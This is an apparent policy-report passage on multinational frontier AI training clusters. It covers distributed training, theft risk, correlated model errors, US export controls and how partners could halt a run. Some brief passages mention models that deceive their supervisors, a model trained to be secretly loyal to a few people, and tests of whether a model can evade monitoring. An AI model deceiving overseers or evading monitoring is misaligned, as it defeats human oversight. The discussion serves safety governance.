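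Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, which is more than the distance from Helsinki to Lisbon. The chips would take about 4.8 seconds to process each batch of data, and the sites would then need about 0.22 seconds to exchange their adjustments to the model. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, this would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

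The links would need about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Permits might be a bigger obstacle than fibre, especially if the route crossed several countries.

Partners with slower connections could use Google's method, which needs about a hundredth of the network capacity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion weights, trained this way across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, was as good as one trained in a single data centre.

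Google's groups do not have to use identical chips, either. Douillard and colleagues tested a combination of two types of Google chip, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest, and then added more variation in speed. The model trained without any group waiting for another was about as good as when all of them waited. So one partner's slower chips would not have to hold up everyone else's in a joint cluster.

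Another test started with four groups and let up to 12 more join for part of the run. Training used the same total amount of computation but took 38% less time. A method like this might let EFAI, the new European laboratory, combine its members' supercomputers for one large run.

None of these tests combines great distance with frontier size. Nvidia's test used a few thousand chips, Meta's buildings are fairly close together, and the largest model in Google's paper has 9 billion weights. Epoch AI's 23 sites are hypothetical. The results suggest a divided run is practical for partners in neighbouring countries, but they would be wise to try a medium-sized one first.

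### What a second site would protect

Dividing a run between two sites creates redundancy only if each site holds a complete copy of the model and the software can continue with one site missing. If every step needs both sites, a failure at either one, or in the link between them, stops the run.

Suppose two equal sites share a three-month run that works this way, and a fire destroys one of them halfway through. The other would need three more months to finish the run instead of one and a half. If the partners had only one site and lost it, they would have to rebuild it or find other chips, and at recent speeds a new one-gigawatt site takes at least a year to build.

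| Cause of failure | Would a second site help? |
|---|---|
| Fire or flood | Yes |
| Loss of grid power | Yes, if the sites use separate grids or have their own generators |
| The host government closes its site or withdraws | Yes, if the other site is in another country and has a recent checkpoint |
| A design flaw in the chips or their built-in software | Only if the sites use different makes |
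| A halt at the main chip factory | Not with replacements, though both sites could keep running for a while |
| A mistake in the training software or data | No |

Sites in different countries may still share a grid. The blackout of April 2025 cut power across Spain and Portugal, so a site in each country could have lost its supply at the same time. Large clusters can also strain a grid. When thousands of chips pause together, for example to save a checkpoint, a data centre's power use can change by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

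If a host government withdraws, the second site lets the other partners continue. But they would not get back the copy of the model at the first site, which the departing host might then control, and this could lead to harm.

Shared suppliers are the hardest common cause of failure to remove. Two sites with Nvidia chips depend on the same designer and much of the same software. Buying Google's chips for one site would protect against a flaw in Nvidia's design, but TSMC in Taiwan makes the advanced chips for both companies. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory beside the processors, so a bad batch could affect both sites. Memory was the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip run, at 22.9%.

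If TSMC stopped production, installed chips would keep working, but those at both sites would gradually wear out and become outdated together. A stock of spare chips would help more than a second site, although stored chips also become outdated.

Google's method makes it more realistic to use different chips at each site, because the sites work more independently than in a tightly connected run. ALMA's partners could likewise use three makes of antenna because each antenna worked as a separate machine. But engineers would have to write and maintain software for both makes of chip, and Google has reported mixing only its own chips.

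### More copies for a thief to steal

The training methods that best tolerate the loss of a site also put a complete copy of the model at every site. How much this adds to the risk of theft depends on the attack. A senior engineer with access to the whole system could steal the weights regardless of the number of sites. But an attacker who has to break into a site can choose the least secure one, and standards may differ widely if each partner guards its own site.

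Instead of building a second site, the partners could more cheaply store encrypted checkpoints at another location that has no AI chips, and keep the key elsewhere. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up perhaps 15 terabytes, including the weights and the training method's working values. Storing it costs almost nothing compared with the training run. The partners would not have a second running copy to guard, and after a fire they would need new computing capacity but would not lose months of work.

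A second site therefore reduces delivery failures caused by problems at a single site, but it increases the risk of theft. This trade is good for models that would do little harm if stolen. For the most dangerous models, the partners might reasonably accept a greater risk of delay and train at one well-guarded site.

### One project or several?

Two sites run by one project still depend on the same researchers, methods and leaders. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should keep several competing projects or merge them into one. The paper is a rough research note that mainly concludes that nobody should be confident about the answer, though it tentatively argues that merging would do more harm than good.

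The usual argument for merging is that competing companies may neglect safety to stay ahead. Forethought thinks a merger would reduce this pressure, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could reduce it too. Competition can also encourage safety, because rivals have a reason to examine each other's models and to publish safety research so that they look responsible.

A merged project would have more computing power and might gain a bigger lead over China, which would give it time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

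Forethought prefers several projects mainly because a single one would concentrate too much power. No rival would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and nothing would force the project to sell its best systems to the public. A few people could also more easily train a model secretly loyal to them. Governments could write rules against all this, but a powerful enough project might ignore them.

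Duplicating projects could strengthen or weaken security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, whoever runs them, so one large project might not be easier to defend than several smaller ones.

The number of projects matters most for accidents, because each additional project could cause one. If a single project had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, five independent projects would carry the same overall risk only if each had about a 1% chance. Competition would have to make every project about five times safer, which seems unlikely. Having several projects is therefore much easier to justify as protection against the misuse of power than against accidents.

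Several projects can also try different technical approaches, as NASA did with its two crew vehicles. This makes it less likely that every project will fail to deliver, but a safer design protects the public only if the other projects adopt it or stop.

Forethought suggests arrangements between the two extremes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly less advanced models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several projects could continue, but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either system matters more than the number of projects.

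Forethought's 2026 proposal tentatively favours a single international project over private companies or an American government project. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since several governments in one project could restrain each other from the inside. How well that would work depends on whether the other governments could stop the strongest member, and the United States would be hard to stop with 52% of the votes and half the data centres.

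American and Chinese companies will keep training frontier models whatever Europe does, so European governments cannot choose to have only one project in the world. A joint European laboratory that trained frontier models would add another. It would give Europe some independence and another model to compare with the others, but it would also slightly increase the number of places where an accident or theft could happen.

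### Do different models make different mistakes?

Comparing two projects' models is useful only if the models sometimes make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models that answered another 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

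If the models had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% of the time on the first set and 33% on the second. They actually agreed 42% and 60% of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers choosing applicants to interview for the same job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

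Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that two good models will often agree because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with five options. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree 79% of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. Independent models score 0 and identical ones can score up to 1.

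Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty accounted for little of this trend.

They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Alibaba model marked a smaller Alibaba model as right 71% of the time and a Meta model as right 67%, although the Meta model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. If one project used its model to check a similar model from another project, the result could be too generous in the same way.

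These studies may exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would often choose the same ones. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. The studies also tested models that are now old.

A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found a similar pattern, though in a narrow subject. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

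However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Different models get different questions right, but a vote can't show which model is right on a given question. The partners should have a person investigate when two projects' models give different answers, and should be only a little more confident in an answer when the models agree.

All of these tests measured knowledge and judgement, not whether models from different projects would share dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. Developers use similar methods and train on much of the same public text, so it would be risky to assume that their models would not share such tendencies.

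Similarity between models also weakens the argument that each new project greatly increases the risk of an accident. A second project with the same flaw as the first adds less new danger, but it is also less likely to reveal the flaw in time.

### Separate teams inside one project

Partners could get some of the benefits of a second project by duplicating the people who check the first one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features in case the United States merges its AGI projects, but takes no position on whether it should. The features draw on interviews with experts, and nobody has tried them together.

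Several of the features involve deliberate overlap. Each approach to AI safety would have its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work, and the teams would meet regularly to compare results. The people who measure the risk of disaster would be separate from those responsible for reducing it. Both technical staff and senior leaders could call an emergency pause, so one group could still act on a warning that the other ignored.

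The project's leaders would also receive a report on a model's abilities on regular dates (such as the end of each quarter), after a set increase in computing power, and whenever the model showed any ability on a list of dangerous ones. The last condition might still prompt a report if a model improved unexpectedly between scheduled ones.

Duplicating safety checks can directly reduce harmful failures, because a dangerous model has to get past every check. It does not require training a second model, and it is cheap. A hundred extra specialists at €500,000 each would cost €50 million a year, about what the hypothetical cluster costs to own and run for two days.

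The weakness is that all the teams might answer to the same leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs, and would let staff appeal anonymously through a representative. In a multinational project, different governments could also employ some of the checkers. A director under pressure to release a model could overrule an internal team, but would find it harder to silence a team paid by another partner.

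## Where does the comparison with science projects break down?

Partners in science projects could usually wait for their machines, and few people wanted to steal the results. Partners in a frontier training cluster have less time, and their product is more dangerous. They also depend on outsiders for chips, compete with companies that are already ahead, and may need to stop work quickly. Some of the arrangements used in science projects can still work under these conditions, but others would fail.

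### Treaties are slow and chips age quickly

Petropoulos and colleagues expect an AI chip to last about four years. The table compares that lifespan with the time partners took, or plan to take, between signing an agreement and first using what they built.

| Project | Signed | First use | Time | Four-year chip lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | August 1964 | First satellite, April 1965 | 8 months | 0.2 |
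| ISS | January 1998 (earlier agreement in 1988) | First long-term crew, November 2000 | Almost 3 years, or 12 from the earlier agreement | 0.7, or 3 |
| SKA | March 2019 | Test observations for scientists, planned for the end of 2026 | Almost 8 years | 1.9 |
| ITER | November 2006 | Research, planned for 2034 | About 28 years | 7 |

Chips fall behind newer ones well before they wear out. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a new cluster's share of total capacity shrinks quickly while its partners wait for a treaty.

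The gigafactory scheme should be faster because parliaments have no new treaty to ratify. If the first site opened in mid-2028, that would be about two and a half years after the EU's January 2026 regulation, quicker than any of the three science projects. But a consortium that chose its chips when it wrote its bid would still open with old ones.

The best reply to this objection is that partners can start work before a treaty is finished and leave some details out of it. COMSAT ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the founding agreements existed, and the space station agencies worked under a provisional arrangement while their parliaments considered the treaty. Both projects also left many details for later.

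ITER's approach would fail for a compute cluster, because it assigns each partner particular components years in advance. A partner that promised a certain chip in 2027 might deliver it when the others no longer wanted it. The SKA's approach would need a smaller change. Its members commit money for a decade and can amend the schedule only unanimously, whereas partners in a cluster would do better to agree on a new budget for each generation of chips. A treaty that settles only the voting rules and how to divide each budget would work well for a cluster.

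### A product that anyone can copy

SKA members lose little by publishing, because a telescope's findings are no less useful when more astronomers read them. Publishing a model's weights is a much bigger step. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. They also lose control if the weights are stolen.

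The methods used to train a model are valuable too. METR, an outside evaluator, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with unusually wide access from Anthropic. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers.

This secrecy conflicts with one of the main benefits of a joint laboratory. Hoos and Irgens want researchers to spend time at a "CERN for AI" and then take their knowledge home, which is how a small member without its own laboratory gets much of its return. In a frontier project, the same researchers could take home the methods behind a dangerous model. Partners could limit what staff do after they leave, but stricter limits would reduce what a small member gains from sending its best people.

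The space station's rules on secrets would not be enough for a joint AI project either. The station's partners could hide the design of their modules from one another because they only had to agree on how the modules connected. Partners that train a single model together have to trust everyone with access to it. Belfield expects companies may need help from their own country's intelligence and security agencies to protect model weights against foreign states. In a joint project, several countries' agencies would have to accept the same security standard and give one another's citizens security clearances.

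Partners can make a model more like a telescope by sharing access to it instead of copies of its weights. The project would keep the weights at one or two guarded sites and give each partner a share of the computing hours to run the model for its users. Science projects' usual rules on access time would then apply, but partners without a copy would depend on the host for access.

Partners in a jointly funded AI project would need new rules for sharing benefits. SKA members do not expect their telescopes to make a profit, but a capable model could earn a great deal of money, and the partners would have to decide in advance how to divide it. Intelsat charged users and paid investors a return, which is a better starting point than anything in the science treaties. But Intelsat did not have to decide whether a customer was too dangerous to serve, as the AI partners would.

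### A veto held by someone outside the project

If Russia had used its de facto veto on the space station, it would have lost the station too. The United States, by contrast, could stop a joint cluster that it had no part in and lose only a customer.

The American government has already shown that it can cut off access to finished models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

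The Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest AI models, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

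On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a wider launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the president's order of 2 June said it created no licensing requirement. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it, so critics cannot check what it requires. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

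These events matter most for the American-led projects that Belfield and Forethought propose. If allies paid for a model trained in the United States, an order like the one in June could lock out their users and even their staff at the laboratory. Allies would need a written guarantee of access that binds both the American government and the company running the project.

A project without the United States would avoid this risk to its models but would still need American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the latest controls, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS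 (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the purpose is to stop companies getting round limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has a score of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them, less than 1% of the smallest gigafactory. Several features of the rule would affect a joint cluster:

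- The government adds up computing power across linked data centres, so partners could not avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among several countries.
- The control continues after delivery. If the partners later rented spare hours to a Chinese company, moving or re-exporting the chips for that purpose could require a licence.
- A foreign product that contains covered American chips is not exempt, however small a part of it they make up.

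European partners could comply simply by not selling much computing power to Chinese companies. Complying would be much harder if they copied ITER, which has China as a full partner, because a Chinese company's share of the computing hours could easily exceed the threshold.

The other lesson is that the terms can change quickly. The same rule also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or user is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. The government released the text on 16 November, so a locally owned joint project in Singapore would have had three days' notice before the rule took effect, while an American competitor there might not have needed a licence.

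The rule also formally ended a worldwide licensing system that included export controls on some model weights. The previous administration had announced the system in January 2025, and the current one had refused to enforce it since May of that year. Partners in a project meant to last decades would have to plan for several more such changes.

This power has limits. Chips that are already running would keep working. Cody argues that the June controls were hard to sustain because people could get similar capabilities elsewhere, although this is less true of chips. Europe also makes equipment that the chip industry needs, so each side could hurt the other. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China at every stage of AI production and should not give up valuable partnerships to try.

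A treaty among the partners cannot remove a veto held by the United States, which is outside the partnership. The partners would need a separate supply agreement with it, perhaps with a long notice period and a promise not to restrict chips they had already paid for. The June episode strengthens the case for an independent model, but the November rule shows that such a model would still depend on the US government for its chips.

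### Companies that are already ahead

CERN's members did not have to worry that a company would finish a larger collider first. A joint AI project would start behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the gap is wider than it looks from their public models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes data that Anthropic published on three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If EFAI set out to match Fable 5.2, its target would already be out of date when it starts work in 2027.

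The leaders may also be extending their lead, because their models help them build the next ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, though METR stressed how uncertain the evidence was. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in computing power for experiments. On either estimate, Anthropic's lead comes from strong internal models and large amounts of computing power for research, which a new laboratory would lack.

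Intelsat comes closest to a counterexample, since AT&T was planning its own satellites before the joint network existed. But Congress could choose COMSAT rather than AT&T to represent the United States in a global system, and European governments have no such power over American AI companies. NASA is a more useful precedent. It let SpaceX develop a cheaper rocket and then bought flights. Governments could likewise hire a leading AI company, as Forethought suggests.

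The rivals might also agree to slow down. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits on its models and not cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures. If the leading laboratories paused, a public laboratory could catch up more easily. However, a laboratory that ignored the limits to catch up would give the others a reason to abandon them.

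The science model therefore fails if governments expect it to produce the world's best AI on a science project's timetable. It works better for research that AI companies have less reason to do, such as open research, or for guaranteeing public researchers some computing time.

### Is computing power really the scarce resource?

Joint projects make most sense when the expensive machine is what everyone lacks. Belfield assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models, and accepts that a joint project would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed this.

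Researchers call the improvement algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as a fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that such progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

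At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, the smallest gigafactory could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Even the 100 million GPU-hours a year provisionally reported for EFAI would provide slightly more than that. If building a frontier model took only one training run, Europe would already have nearly enough chips.

It takes much more than one run, because researchers first have to find out which methods work. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli uses a simple model of how it combines with labour, whether human or AI:

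software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Doubling only the computing power raises the pace of progress by about 37%, doubling only the labour raises it by 46%, and doubling both doubles it. These figures depend on exponents that are assumed rather than measured, but the general point is reasonable. A project that spent nearly all its money on chips would have too few people to use them well.

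Other studies disagree about how much researchers can do on small machines. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past advances and estimated that researchers could have made half of them with only eight H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some advances help even small models, but that those that depend on a lot of computing power often bring the biggest gains.

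The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over an older design, the LSTM, at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which switching to the transformer was equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power for a run of about 10¹⁵ operations, and a 28-fold increase at 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated a 91-fold increase at the scale on which the transformer's inventors introduced it in 2017. A small laboratory might invent such a method and never learn how good it was. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. A laboratory without a large cluster could not do this at the same scale.

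Data may matter more than either the design or the training method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 with the best public training methods of those years. Newer data made training about 12 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. Their tests used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and advances like the transformer would show smaller gains at that scale. Still, many countries without a chip industry could contribute data from national archives, broadcasters and public records in their own languages.

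Sharing the cost of computing power therefore still makes sense, but the partners should spend more of the budget on researchers, data and many medium-sized experiments, and less on one enormous run.

Algorithmic progress does more to weaken rules that use computing power to decide which models are dangerous. Belfield wrote in 2024 that governments were settling on 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, and so also below the 10²⁷ limit in Forethought's draft treaty. A limit low enough to catch them would require inspectors to watch many more companies and data centres.

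### Who can stop a training run?

Science projects often stop for repairs, and their engineers rarely need a vote to switch a machine off. Their councils make slower decisions, such as setting budgets and admitting new members. But a frontier AI project might find evidence halfway through a training run that its model is dangerous, and the partners might disagree about that evidence.

Consensus is badly suited to governing shared AI compute. The ITER council would act only unanimously, which slowed the project for years, and even the faster board that Bigot created met about once a month. A gigafactory could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations between two such meetings. Under Intelsat's interim agreements, a smaller majority could settle a dispute only after 60 days, about twice as long as the run would take.

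A single government can act much faster. One letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take Fable 5 away from every user. But the government had published no standard for when it would do this, and a company could not easily tell whether it was acting on safety concerns or a political grudge. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require the government to disclose its actions, let courts review them, and possibly allow Congress to overrule them.

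NASA's emergency powers on the space station are a workable version of this, and they would carry over to a cluster with some changes. The partners could give these powers to a safety officer instead of the largest partner, set a time limit, and require a vote before training resumes, as in the two-partner pause suggested for the hypothetical cluster.

They would also need to agree on what should trigger a halt. Pachocki's proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It is easy to track during a run, but it misses much of what makes a model capable. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, although its loss was worse than that of GPT-4.5, which scored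 137. The companies use different data to measure loss and tested the models under different conditions, so these comparisons are approximate.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good answers, which might create new risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Outside evaluators with access to the laboratory would take part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants them to have the same access as employees, according to the outline in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such access may be easier to arrange at a joint project than at a company, because the partners already expect to send their own staff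 to work there.

Finally, the partners must be able to check that a halted run has really stopped, especially if the host wanted it to continue. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the calculation. The same test could show the other partners that the chips were idle. It would not show whether someone had copied the latest checkpoint and resumed training elsewhere, so a halt would also require locking away the saved weights, a rule that no telescope or reactor treaty needs.
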